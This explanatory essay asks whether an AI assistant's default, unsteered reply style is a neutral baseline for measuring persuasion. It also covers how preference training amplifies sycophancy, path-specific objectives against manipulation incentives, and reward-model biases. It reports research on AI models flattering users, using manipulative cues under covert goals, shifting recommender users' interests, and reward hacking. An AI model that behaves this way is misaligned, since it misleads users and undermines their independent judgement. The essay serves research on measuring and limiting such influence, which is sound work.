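# Using an AI assistant's default style as the neutral baseline for judging its messages

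## What is a baseline presentation, and why use the model's own default?

Researchers who study AI persuasion often want to know how much the wording of a message, apart from its facts, changes what a reader believes or does. To find out, they compare the message with another version that contains the same information. For assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, the easiest version to obtain is the default reply, which the assistant gives when nobody has asked for a particular style. It is an open question whether this reply is a neutral baseline, because training has already shaped its style.

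Suppose a user asks an assistant whether magnesium helps with sleep. Schuster, Cycelskij and colleagues (2025), in *Magnesium Bisglycinate Supplementation in Healthy Adults Reporting Poor Sleep*, describe a four-week trial in which 155 adults who slept poorly took either 250 mg of magnesium a day or a placebo. Scores on an insomnia questionnaire fell by 3.9 points in the magnesium group and by 2.3 in the placebo group, a difference the researchers rate as small. An observational study, *Magnesium supplements, sleep quality, and nocturnal leg cramps*, found no association between the supplements and sleep. Here is an answer in the form of a plain note, invented for illustration like the two that follow it:

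> Magnesium may improve sleep slightly. In a four-week trial of 155 adults who slept poorly, insomnia scores fell by 3.9 points on 250 mg a day and by 2.3 points on a placebo. An observational study found no link between magnesium supplements and sleep. If you take other medicines, it's best to ask a pharmacist first.

A typical assistant might reply like this:

> Great question, and it's smart to look at the evidence before you buy anything! Magnesium may help a little. Here's what the research shows:
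>
> - **A four-week trial (155 poor sleepers):** insomnia scores fell 3.9 points on 250 mg a day, compared with 2.3 on a placebo.
> - **An observational study:** no link between magnesium supplements and sleep.
>
> So you might notice a slight improvement. If you take other medicines, it's worth checking with your pharmacist first. I hope you get some better nights soon!

And a sales pitch might run:

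> Tired of staring at the ceiling? In a four-week trial, 155 poor sleepers put magnesium to the test, and insomnia scores dropped a full 3.9 points on just 250 mg a day. The placebo managed only 2.3! True, one observational study found no link between supplements and sleep, but slightly better nights may be closer than you think. (On other medicines? Ask your pharmacist first.)

The *content* of a message is its claims, evidence and recommendations. The note, the reply and the pitch have nearly the same content but differ in *presentation*, which covers tone, confidence, length, order, formatting, warmth and flattery. The assistant's reply opens with a compliment and closes with good wishes. In the pitch, the contrary study gets only half a sentence, between two encouragements. Content and presentation overlap slightly even here, since a reader could take "only 2.3" as a claim that the gap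 is large.

Now suppose a researcher shows each version to a separate group and asks how likely they are, from 0 to 100, to buy magnesium. The averages are 40 for the note, 50 for the assistant's reply and 56 for the pitch. The wording of the pitch moved its readers by 16 points compared with the note, or by 6 compared with the assistant's reply. Both figures are correct. Adding a group that reads nothing would not settle which figure to use, because the gap between that group and the pitch's readers mixes the effect of the facts with the effect of the wording. The researcher has to choose which version to subtract, and that version is the *baseline presentation*.

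Real experiments have the same difficulty. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested how well Google's Gemini 3 Pro could sway 10,101 participants on policy, finance and health. In the health part, participants who chose sleep as their topic compared two invented supplements. One worked within 20 minutes for 90% of users but left 30% groggy the next morning, while the other took 60 to 90 minutes and had few side effects. These participants all read the facts on a plain information card. Some then chatted with the model, which had instructions to favour one supplement, while a control group turned over six cards with made-up user reviews. The review cards were also slanted, since three praised the favoured supplement and three criticised its rival.

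The researchers reported the model's success as odds relative to this control group. In health, when the model had a goal but no instruction to manipulate, it strengthened participants' leanings less often than the cards did. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because the cards were unusually persuasive in that domain. A low odds ratio alone doesn't show whether the model persuaded poorly or the cards persuaded well.

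### Where the default comes from

A *base model* is a language model that has learned only to predict text. Given a question, it may answer or continue with more questions like it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual steps for turning a base model into an assistant. The model first goes through *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), where it trains on example replies written by people or existing models. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model writes its own replies, reward signals score them, and an update makes high-scoring replies more likely. This is *preference training* when the scores reflect what people prefer, or what a *reward model* predicts they will prefer. The *default style* is the presentation that the trained assistant produces when nobody has asked for a particular style.

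That style may include *sycophancy*, which means telling users what they want to hear by agreeing, yielding or flattering without good reason. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers on the subject and surveyed 106 experts. They treat sycophancy as a pattern in a model's outputs and assume nothing about intent.

Sycophancy can change the content of a reply, as when an assistant drops a correct answer because the user objects, or only its presentation, as when it wraps the same facts in praise. Most research concerns open capitulation on checkable claims, which 44 papers in the review covered. Only five covered replies that put the user's comfort first through warmth, reassurance or the avoidance of unwelcome feedback. Nearly all the experts (94.3%) agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but they were divided on whether a deferential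 tone or softened criticism counts. There is therefore no agreed test for certifying that a default style is free of sycophancy in its presentation, which is the part that matters most to a study of wording.

*Steering* is any intervention meant to change the style or goal of a reply. It usually consists of written instructions that the model receives before the user's message. OpenAI's developer guide *Shaping your agent’s personality* recommends such instructions to control tone, level of detail and style. Researchers can also steer a model by adjusting its internal activity while it writes. *Unsteered output* is a reply given without either kind of steering.

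Giving a model a goal counts as steering even without any advice on style. In one condition, Akbulut and colleagues gave their model a covert goal but did not ask it to manipulate anyone, and 8.8% of its replies in the policy conversations still contained manipulative cues such as appeals to fear or guilt. When they explicitly told it to use such cues, 30.3% of its replies contained them.

### The case for the default

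A model's default answer is easy to obtain. A researcher who puts a question to a steered model can get the default with one more query to the same model without the steering, even for an obscure question. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, some under minimal instructions and some under an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. For human answers on the same topics, they depended on what people had already posted on Reddit. They compared 372 human responses with 7,657 model turns.

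Using the model's own default as the baseline also holds the model and the question constant, so the steered and unsteered replies tend to cover nearly the same content. The unsteered reply serves as an experimental control because the researcher changes only the instruction. Even someone who doubts that the default is neutral should accept that the difference between the two replies estimates the effect of the steering.

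Perhaps the best argument for using the default as the baseline is that it is what people actually get. For a company considering adding a persuasive instruction to its chatbot, or a regulator who wants to know what such an instruction does to customers, the realistic alternative is the ordinary product. A comparison with a perfectly dry note that no customer would see wouldn't show them what the instruction changes in practice. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) takes this approach. Its Baseline treatment uses GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 as they ordinarily behave, and the experiment compares them with more sycophantic chatbots.

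What people actually get by default depends on their settings and how they access the model. ChatGPT users can choose a base style and tone, and according to an OpenAI help page, saved memories and custom instructions work alongside that choice and may override parts of it. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports variation by access route. A researcher who uses "the default" as a baseline should specify the model, date, access route and settings.

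### What "unsteered" leaves open

A reply is "unsteered" if nobody intervened while the model was answering. Developers may still have shaped it as thoroughly as a steered reply, but earlier and for every user at once, through the example replies and reward signals they chose over months of training.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that, by its own account, made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It began withdrawing the update on April 28. A researcher who collected ordinary replies on the weekend in between, and again a week later, would have ended up with two different baselines without steering the model. Late that Sunday, OpenAI also reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before the user types anything. Even an "unsteered" reply in a consumer app may therefore be shaped by instructions the user never sees.

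Switching to another company's model would not obviously solve the problem. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* reports results for 102 models beyond those in its experiment, from 17 companies, and every one gave more considerations in favour of the user's initial leaning than against it. Of these, 73.5% were less sycophantic than the Baseline treatment. The experiment can still show the effect of extra sycophancy, but its baseline already favours the user's initial leaning, and somewhat more than most of the other models do.

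### Three senses of "neutral"

Much of the appeal of the default comes from the word "neutral", which people use in at least three senses.

"Neutral" sometimes means usual. The Daily Star's *How to customise ChatGPT's personality* lists seven styles, from Professional to Cynical, alongside a "'Default' neutral option". Neutral here means the setting that nobody has changed, much as people hear their own town's accent as no accent. The default style also varies by supplier. Poungpeth and colleagues found that Qwen3 leaned towards encouragement and affirmation, and Claude Sonnet 4 towards logic and evidence, so a reply typical of one would be out of character for the other.

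A message can also be neutral in the sense that no one intended it to persuade. People seem to respond to intent. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) compared unlabelled chats, chats with an "AI generated" badge, and chats with a banner that also disclosed the bot's instructions to change the participant's opinion. Disclosing the persuasive intent reduced persuasion. But a message can still influence people without that intent. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes intent from *incentive*, which exists whenever influencing people would increase a system's reward in training. Training can reward replies that influence users even if no designer wanted that, and a model can pick up manipulative habits by imitating human text that contains them.

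The third sense, in which a presentation is neutral if it has no undue effect on belief, matters most for a study of influence. Some effects are warranted, since somebody who was certain that magnesium cures insomnia ought to become less certain after reading the plain note. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about treating a person's initial state as the baseline: people change without being manipulated, and many changes are improvements, as when a news service keeps its readers informed. Judging whether an effect is undue therefore requires a standard for how far the evidence should move a reader. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) builds such a standard into its *policy baseline*, which is what would have happened had a "default trustworthy policy" acted instead. That policy has to be trustworthy as well as the default.

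The assistant's reply about magnesium is neutral in the first sense and, as far as anyone's instructions go, in the second. Whether it is neutral in the third sense has to be tested. Its compliment and good wishes might make readers keener on magnesium than a small effect in one trial warrants, or they might have no effect. Counting rhetorical devices would not settle the question. Poungpeth and colleagues found at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of the 7,657 model turns they annotated, and they caution that using a technique does not show that a message persuades. The pitch aims to sell, but it could still be neutral in the third sense, since a reader who had wrongly written off magnesium might come away with a fairly accurate view.

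A researcher could use a baseline other than the model's default. One option is text from a base model, which has not gone through assistant training. Another is human writing; Poungpeth and colleagues used the ten most upvoted comments under each Reddit post from which they had drawn a question. A researcher could also create a neutral version deliberately. The plain note about magnesium is one attempt, and the "neutral AI" in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) is another. That AI had instructions to stay impartial and offer several perspectives. Its instructions on tone, formatting and conversational style were the same as those for the study's sycophantic AI.

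## What does a comparison miss when the default is its zero point?

Write b(c, p) for the average belief that readers hold, on a scale from 0 to 1, after reading content c in presentation p. In the magnesium example, this could be how likely readers think it is that a month of magnesium would improve their sleep. If the plain note is the baseline, the effect of any presentation splits into two parts:

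> b(c, p) − b(c, plain) = [b(c, p) − b(c, default)] + [b(c, default) − b(c, plain)]

The equation holds for any numbers because b(c, default) is subtracted once and added once, so it cancels out. A researcher who uses the default as the baseline measures only the first bracket and misses the second, which is the effect of the default style itself. If p is the default, the first bracket is b(c, default) − b(c, default), which is zero. The default would score zero however strongly it influenced its readers, so the score is no evidence that it is neutral.

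An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the average belief is 0.60 after the plain note, 0.68 after the assistant's default reply and 0.74 after the sales pitch. The pitch raises belief by 0.14 compared with the plain note, but by only 0.06 compared with the default reply, because the default style itself adds 0.08. Suppose also that a regulator flags any presentation that shifts belief by more than 0.07 in either direction.

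| Version | Belief | Shift from default | Flagged? | Shift from plain note | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain note | 0.60 | −0.08 | Yes | 0 | No |
| Default reply | 0.68 | 0 | No | +0.08 | Yes |
| Sales pitch | 0.74 | +0.06 | No | +0.14 | Yes |

If the regulator uses the default as the baseline, they pass the pitch and flag the plain note. If they use the plain note instead, they flag both the default and the pitch. All three verdicts change, even though readers' beliefs stay the same. Ignoring downward shifts would stop the regulator from flagging the note, but with the default as the baseline, they would then flag nothing.

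The same gap appears in research on how to stop AI agents from causing unnecessary damage while they do a task. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes penalties that grow with the distance between the actual state of the world and a baseline state, such as the one that would have followed if the agent had done nothing. With that baseline, the penalty misses any harm that doing nothing would also have caused. In the paper's example, an agent is driving a car on a winding road. If it did nothing, the car would crash and the coffee in it would spill anyway, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling the coffee.

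Proposals for limiting AI influence can take the same form as the regulator's rule. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) would compare a person's expected preferences under an AI system with those under a baseline policy, and cap the difference both at each step and in total. If the baseline policy is the assistant's own default behaviour, the difference is zero at every step, so the default assistant satisfies any cap, however it changes people over years of use. Kanwal and Tran don't specify a baseline. They suggest that minimal intervention may suit some settings and a human tutor may suit education, and they treat the choice as one that carries normative commitments.

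They also propose a constraint based on evidence: the expected factual error in beliefs that shape preferences should not grow. This can catch a misleading default, but whether a reply passes depends on the reader's starting belief. Suppose the evidence warrants a belief of 0.60. If the default reply moves a reader from 0.50 to 0.68, the error shrinks from 0.10 to 0.08 and the reply passes. For a reader who was already at 0.60, the same reply creates an error of 0.08 and fails.

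### Which conclusions survive a change of baseline

Moving the baseline from the default to the plain note adds 0.08 to all three scores, so the gaps between them stay the same. The pitch beats the default by 0.06 either way (0.06 − 0, or 0.14 − 0.08). For any two presentations p and q and any baseline presentation p₀:

> [b(c, p) − b(c, p₀)] − [b(c, q) − b(c, p₀)] = b(c, p) − b(c, q)

Ranking by signed shift therefore gives the same order (pitch, default, note) under both baselines. A researcher who only wants to know which of five prompts persuades most can safely compare each with the default.

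The choice of zero point can change how messages rank by the size of their shift, regardless of direction. The plain note has the largest shift of the three when measured from the default, but the smallest when measured from itself. The sign of an effect can change too. A more hedged reply that left readers at 0.64 would appear to make them warier of magnesium relative to the default (0.68) but keener relative to the plain note (0.60). Statements such as "twice as persuasive" also depend on the zero point. A stronger pitch that brought belief to 0.80 would have double the effect of the first pitch relative to the default (0.12 against 0.06), but only about 1.4 times its effect relative to the plain note (0.20 against 0.14).

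Reporting odds ratios, as Akbulut and colleagues did for Gemini, leaves the same problem, except that the two effects multiply instead of adding. A belief of 0.60 corresponds to odds of 1.5. The default multiplies these odds by about 1.42 and the pitch multiplies them by a further 1.34, for a total factor of about 1.90, but a comparison with the default measures only the 1.34.

The ranking result also requires a common baseline, which researchers lose if they compare each company's sales prompt with that company's own default. Suppose all the messages have the same content, and company A's default leaves readers with a belief of 0.68 and its pitch with 0.74, while company B's default leaves them with 0.61 and its pitch with 0.72. B's sales prompt adds 0.11 and A's adds only 0.06, yet A's pitch leaves readers with the higher belief. A developer could also improve its score by making its ordinary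 replies more persuasive, since every sales prompt would then add less.

### Using a default inside training

A baseline can also be part of the training objective. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt's path-specific objectives, discussed earlier for their "trustworthy" default policy, use a baseline to remove an agent's incentive to manipulate people.

Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world *delicate state* if designers struggle to specify a good reward for it and deliberate action there can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs might be an example, since designers may be unable to rank them or may consider it unethical to try. Farquhar and colleagues therefore remove any reward for controlling beliefs, rather than trying to reward the right ones.

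An agent has an incentive to control something when a causal path runs from its action, through that thing, to its reward. For an assistant that earns a commission, the path runs from the message to the reader's belief, then to the purchase and the reward. Training with a path-specific objective blocks this path as follows:

1. The designers choose a default action.
2. They work out what the delicate state would have been if the agent had taken that action.
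3. They score each action the agent might take as if the delicate state had that value, while the rest of the world responds to the action as usual.

Filling in the value in the third step is called *imputing* it. The method builds on the path-specific effects that the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined in 2001. A later paper, *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019), explains that Pearl always defines an effect relative to a reference value. The total effect of a cause is the expected outcome at its actual value minus the expected outcome at the reference value. In this method, the default action is the reference value.

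Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. If the agent takes the long path, it arrives too late and earns a reward of 1. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing in the way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and earns 10. The path-specific agent is scored as if the person were still on the path, where the short route earns nothing, so it goes the long way. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent does take the short path, because it can adapt to the delicate state (here, the person's position) without using it as a means.

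There are three ways to choose the imputed value. With the policy baseline described earlier, the designers simulate a default policy. With a state baseline, they instead use a rule for how the state usually changes, such as a typical drift in opinions about supplements. With a fixed-state baseline, they keep an earlier value, such as the reader's belief before the conversation. Farquhar and colleagues consider the policy baseline the most principled and treat the other two as heuristics. But they don't define "trustworthy", and in their experiment the default policy recommends topics at random.

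A fixed state avoids the question of which policy to trust, but that state may itself be flawed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, consider a therapy chatbot that learns a user's current preferences and then always judges its replies by them. If the user initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would have come to question them later. Similarly, if years of flattery had already misled a person, a fixed-state baseline would have a distorted starting point.

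### What the imputed belief contains

In the magnesium example, suppose the assistant receives a reward of 1 for each sale, and a reader buys only if their belief exceeds 0.65. Ordinary training then rewards the plain note with 0 and both the default reply and the pitch with 1, so the assistant has an incentive to raise the reader's belief above 0.65.

Suppose the designers now impute 0.60, the belief that the plain note would have produced. No presentation earns a sale, so the incentive is gone. It is also gone if they impute 0.68, the belief that the default reply would have produced, because every presentation then earns a sale. Any default removes the incentive, even a blatantly flattering one, as long as it doesn't depend on what the assistant chooses to write. Removing the incentive is therefore no evidence that the default is neutral.

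The imputed level still affects the assistant's other decisions. Suppose a sale requires a checkout page, which costs 0.2 to open. At a belief of 0.60, the page loses 0.2, so the assistant learns not to open it. At 0.68, the page earns 0.8, so the assistant learns to open it for everybody. The second assistant has learned to serve customers whose beliefs include the extra 0.08 from the default style and its flattery. It has no incentive to flatter them further, but it was trained as if the flattered belief were the natural one.

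Blocking every path through belief has another drawback for an assistant whose job is to inform people. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, tried path-specific objectives in two games. In the first, a defender, who may be weak or strong, sends a signal to a possible attacker, and the method made the defender honest. In the second, a signaller knows a number that another player has to bet on, and it can earn points only by influencing that bet. The method blocked that path, so the signaller had no reason to report anything and learned nothing. An alternative called shielding checks each candidate policy for deception and rejects those that fail. It produced the best honest policy in both games. The games are tiny, though, and the check examines every possible situation, which would be hard in a real conversation.

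An assistant would need a narrower restriction that blocks the effect of presentation on belief but not the effect of content. The designers could score each message using b(c, p₀), the belief readers would have formed if they had met the same content c in a baseline presentation p₀. The assistant would then get credit for the content of its messages but not for their presentation.

The choice of baseline presentation therefore also affects which content training favours. Suppose an accurate warning about side effects would lower belief by 0.05 in any presentation. If p₀ is the default, including the warning lowers the imputed belief from 0.68 to 0.63 and loses the assistant a sale, so training favours leaving it out. If p₀ is the plain note, belief falls from 0.60 to 0.55 and there is no sale in either case, so the warning doesn't affect the reward. For a keener reader, the plain baseline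 could create the same bad incentive, and only a better reward would remove it for everyone.

### When influence needs no incentive

Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in a news recommendation simulation from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). Recommenders show topics to simulated users. A good recommendation makes that type of user more likely to return, and users become more interested in whatever topic they see. Every ten steps, the developers' procedure copies the best-performing recommenders and discards the worst. Krueger and colleagues found that this kind of selection made users' interests change faster and further than ordinary training did.

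The version by Farquhar and colleagues had ten types of user and ten types of article. They treated users' interests as delicate but let the recommenders build loyalty, because they saw nothing wrong with winning loyalty through good service. They compared three imputed values: the users' initial interests, the interests that random recommendations would have produced, and those produced by a rule that makes each user's favourite topic slightly more attractive at every step.

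All three reduced the drift in interests compared with uncorrected training, with no noticeable loss of accuracy, and the random-policy baseline did slightly better than the others. But interests also drifted under a recommender that did no learning and picked topics at random, because the simulated users came to like whatever they saw. Random recommendation has no goal and favours no topic, so it is about as impartial a default as one could design. It still changed users' interests, and using it as the zero point hides that change, just as using a default reply hides the second bracket.

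In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues make a rare direct comparison of two baselines. They simulated four recommenders and scored the items users chose by how much the same users would have valued them with other preferences. They did this once with the users' initial preferences and once with the preferences the users would have developed under random recommendations. Higher scores indicate less worrying shifts.

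| Recommender | Score with initial preferences | Score with random-recommender preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term engagement, with penalty for shifts | 6.21 | 4.57 |
| Immediate engagement, with penalty for shifts | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Immediate engagement, no penalty | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement, no penalty | −0.08 | −1.09 |

The order is the same in both columns. This agreement was not guaranteed, because the scores are not simple differences from a common zero, and it suggests that rankings can be fairly robust in practice. A pass mark is less robust, because with a threshold of 5 the best recommender would pass on one baseline and fail on the other.

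Because influence can occur without an incentive, Farquhar and colleagues say their method makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, because most people can think critically and many influences pull them in different directions. Proving that a state is stable is much harder than proving that it is unstable, which takes only one bad outcome from ordinary behaviour.

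For an assistant, stability would mean that its habitual compliments and confident tone do little harm to readers' beliefs, even though nobody chose them for that purpose. The invented 0.08 would violate this condition if the plain note's 0.60 were the belief that the evidence warrants. Krueger and colleagues point out that removing an incentive to change beliefs does not create an incentive to protect them. They see this as an advantage in many cases, since people should be free to change their minds in response to good arguments. But a path-specific assistant might keep sending the pitch for an unrelated reason, such as higher ratings for lively writing, and its score would not reflect the effect on belief.

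### A default that moves with training

Developers often update their assistants, but two conditions set by Farquhar and colleagues weigh against updating the baseline to match. First, the imputed value must not depend on anything the agent's action affects, because a belief that the message can change would restore the incentive. Second, it must not depend on the policy currently in training, because the standard proofs that training converges would no longer apply. In the extreme case, where the designers impute the beliefs that the agent's actual behaviour produces, the method becomes ordinary training.

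A baseline from the current policy can still be useful. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), the agent takes one action and receives feedback on another, drawn independently from the same policy. An action therefore gains no advantage from corrupting the feedback. Farquhar and colleagues class this as a policy baseline whose default is the current policy. The independent draw protects against a single corrupting action, but the baseline still changes whenever the policy does.

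When the baseline moves this way, shifts that each pass a threshold rule can add up to one that would fail it. Suppose that successive versions of an assistant leave readers' belief at 0.60, 0.66, 0.72 and 0.78 after the same content. Each new version shifts belief by 0.06 from its predecessor, so it passes the 0.07 rule. Together they shift belief by 0.18, but no one has compared the newest version with the first.

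Training methods already use resets of this kind for other purposes. Developers often penalise a model in training for moving its reply probabilities too far from those of a *reference model*. If training finds the exact optimum, the new probability of a reply y is proportional to

> π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

where π_ref(y) is its probability under the reference model, r(y) is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If the developers then make the result the new reference and repeat the process, the exponential factor applies again. After k rounds, the result is the same as that of one round with a penalty k times weaker. If one round doubles the odds of a warm reply over a dry one, three rounds take them from 1:1 to 8:1, although each round only doubled the odds it started with.

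Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, recommend resets for this reason. They prove that training with a fixed reference can stall for an exponentially long time, while repeated resets let a model improve in small local steps and still reach the best policy. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a real training run in which the developers reset the reference after progress had stalled or become unstable. Resets may have a further benefit, since Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that they led training to regions where the reward model was more accurate. Resets are useful in training because they let small steps add up to a large move, but that same property is a defect in a baseline for measuring influence.

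Selection between versions could make the ratchet worse by restoring the incentive that the method was meant to remove. Krueger and colleagues show how this can happen in a game where an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward in the current round and raises it in the next. When training rewarded only the current round, the agent learned to defect, as intended. When the researchers trained many agents and repeatedly copied the most successful, the agents often learned to cooperate, because those whose past moves had improved their present situation scored better. An assistant's developers might likewise compare versions by their sales credit under a refreshed default. A version that had raised readers' beliefs before the refresh would then start with a higher imputed belief and could win for that reason.

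A comparison can also miss delayed effects. Krakovna and colleagues discuss an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt, from which it will fall and break some steps later. If the baseline restarts from the latest state at every step, the vase is still intact when the action is evaluated. By the time it breaks, the baseline includes the break too, so the comparison shows no difference. The researchers propose simulating, at the moment of the action, what would follow with and without it. For an assistant, that would mean predicting what a new style would do to regular users over months, before that style becomes the default for the next comparison.

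Keeping a dated copy of an early default is a simpler precaution. In the ratchet example, developers who had kept the first version could compare the fourth with it directly and find the shift of 0.18. They would still need a separate comparison to learn how far the first version's style had moved its readers.

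## How does training give an assistant its default style?

Preference training begins with comparisons. An annotator reads two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these choices and fit a reward model, which gives every reply a score r. They usually link scores to choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

> P(people prefer y to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(y) − r(y′)]))

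Two replies with equal scores each win half the time, and a reply that scores one point higher than the other wins 73% of the time. Conversely, the gap between two replies' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that people pick the higher-scoring one.

Developers then train the assistant to give replies that score highly, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the reference model. At the exact optimum, the probability of each reply is its probability under the reference model multiplied by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the reply's score.

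### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Suppose annotators compare magnesium replies that differ only in an opening compliment, and they pick the version with the compliment 55% of the time. Its score is then higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. Suppose also that the reference model opens 10% of its replies with a compliment. Training multiplies the odds of a compliment by (0.55/0.45)^(1/β), so the outcome depends heavily on the penalty:

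| Penalty strength β | Odds multiplied by | Replies that open with a compliment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 12% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 86% |

With the weakest penalty, 86% of replies open with a compliment, although annotators rejected the compliment in 45% of their comparisons. The reward model scores one reply at a time, so its scores can't reflect how tiresome compliments become when many replies open with one.

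Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by drawing several replies and returning the one with the highest score, which is called *best-of-N* selection. Suppose the reference model writes 16 replies that differ only in whether they include the compliment, and each has a 10% chance of including it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%. Selection then returns a reply with the compliment even if its score is only slightly higher, so a 50.1% preference for the compliment would have the same effect as a 90% one.

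Real replies differ in many ways at once, and a compliment may appear in a careful answer or a careless one. Whether training amplifies a feature therefore depends on how common it is among the highest-scoring replies.

### When training increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, state this condition exactly. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for preference training on human choices.) They count a reply as sycophantic if it endorses a false belief that the user's message conveys. Let A be 1 for a reply that endorses the belief and 0 for one that corrects it. For a given prompt, training changes the rate of agreement by

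> Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / E[exp(r/β)]

where the covariance (Cov) and the average (E) both run over the starting model's replies. Agreement increases exactly when the average of exp(r/β) is higher among the agreeing replies than among the correcting ones. The theorem holds for any measurable feature of a reply, so A could equally mark a bulleted list or a warm greeting.

When the penalty is strong, the condition reduces to a comparison of average scores, but when it is weak, a few very high scores can decide the outcome. Suppose half of the starting model's replies agree with the user and half correct the user. The correcting replies all score 0.5. Nine in ten agreeing replies score 0, and the rest are unusually charming and score 3, so agreeing replies average only 0.3. With β at 10, training lowers the rate of agreement slightly, to 49.6%. With β at 1, the charming replies raise the rate to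 64%, although a comparison of average scores would predict a fall.

The size of the change also depends on the starting model. If that model almost never endorses the false belief, there is little agreement to amplify.

Shapira and colleagues trace the tilt in the scores to comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting one. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits people's choices exactly, agreeing replies get the higher average score when the average log-odds of choosing them across all such pairs are positive. Agreeing replies can therefore win a majority in most pairs and still score lower on average. For example, if annotators choose the agreeing reply 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the error is obvious, the average log-odds are about −0.28 and correcting replies score higher on average.

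Annotators might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that, if shared mistakes matter much, the bias towards agreement should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies. The conjecture is relevant to consumer chatbots, whose users rate answers to their own questions.

The study tested how often real reward models favour agreement by adding user pressure to factual questions, such as a tentative wrong answer or the challenge "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a model wrote 64 replies that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, and public reward models scored them all. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. Best-of-N selection made replies more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others, as the theory predicts. Across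 all prompts, a model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than its SFT predecessor.

The direction of the effect therefore varies by prompt, and the reward models favoured correction on most of these prompts. The test also concerned checkable errors, so it would not detect a compliment on a correct answer.

The proposed correction subtracts a penalty λ from the score of any reply that endorses a false belief. For each prompt, the smallest sufficient penalty is

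> λ = β × ln(m₁/m₀)

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) among agreeing replies and m₀ the average among correcting ones. If m₁ is no larger than m₀, there is no penalty. In the example with β at 1, λ comes to about 0.57 and brings agreement back from 64% to 50%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the policies that agree no more often than the starting model, this one stays closest to the result of uncorrected training.

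They did not try the penalty in a training run. The penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement, which is hard to build when users only imply their beliefs and replies only half endorse them. The correction also uses the starting model's rate of agreement as its baseline and restores that rate, so any sycophancy from earlier stages of training remains. Stage-by-stage tests suggest there can be a lot of it.

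### What reward models favour

For features of presentation, the most direct evidence comes from pairs of replies that differ mainly in one respect. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built such pairs for five features:

- length, meaning extra words that add no substance
- structure, meaning lists in place of prose
- jargon, meaning needless technical terms
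- sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user and praise for the question
- vagueness, meaning many general claims in place of a few specific ones

The researchers used 100 questions for each feature. GPT-4o rewrote a reply to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so both replies in each pair were rewrites. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers compared these verdicts with those of four reward models and three *LLM evaluators*, general assistants (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) that received both replies and had to pick one.

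The models chose the exaggerated reply in more than 60% of cases overall, with rates of 89.5% for structure and 60.1% for length. Their choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The researchers also measured the correlation between having more of a feature and winning the comparison. Averaged over the five features, it was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people, which means the reward model moderately favoured these features when they stood alone, while people slightly disliked them.

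The training data partly explains this style. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the collection used to train all four reward models. When only one of two replies contained a list or similar structure, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time, close to the 55% in the compliment example. In ordinary data, a reply full of technical terms may also be more expert, so a reward model can learn to reward the terms themselves. The reward models later disagreed with people on more than half of the jargon pairs. A slight preference can therefore grow first when developers fit the reward model and again when they optimise against it.

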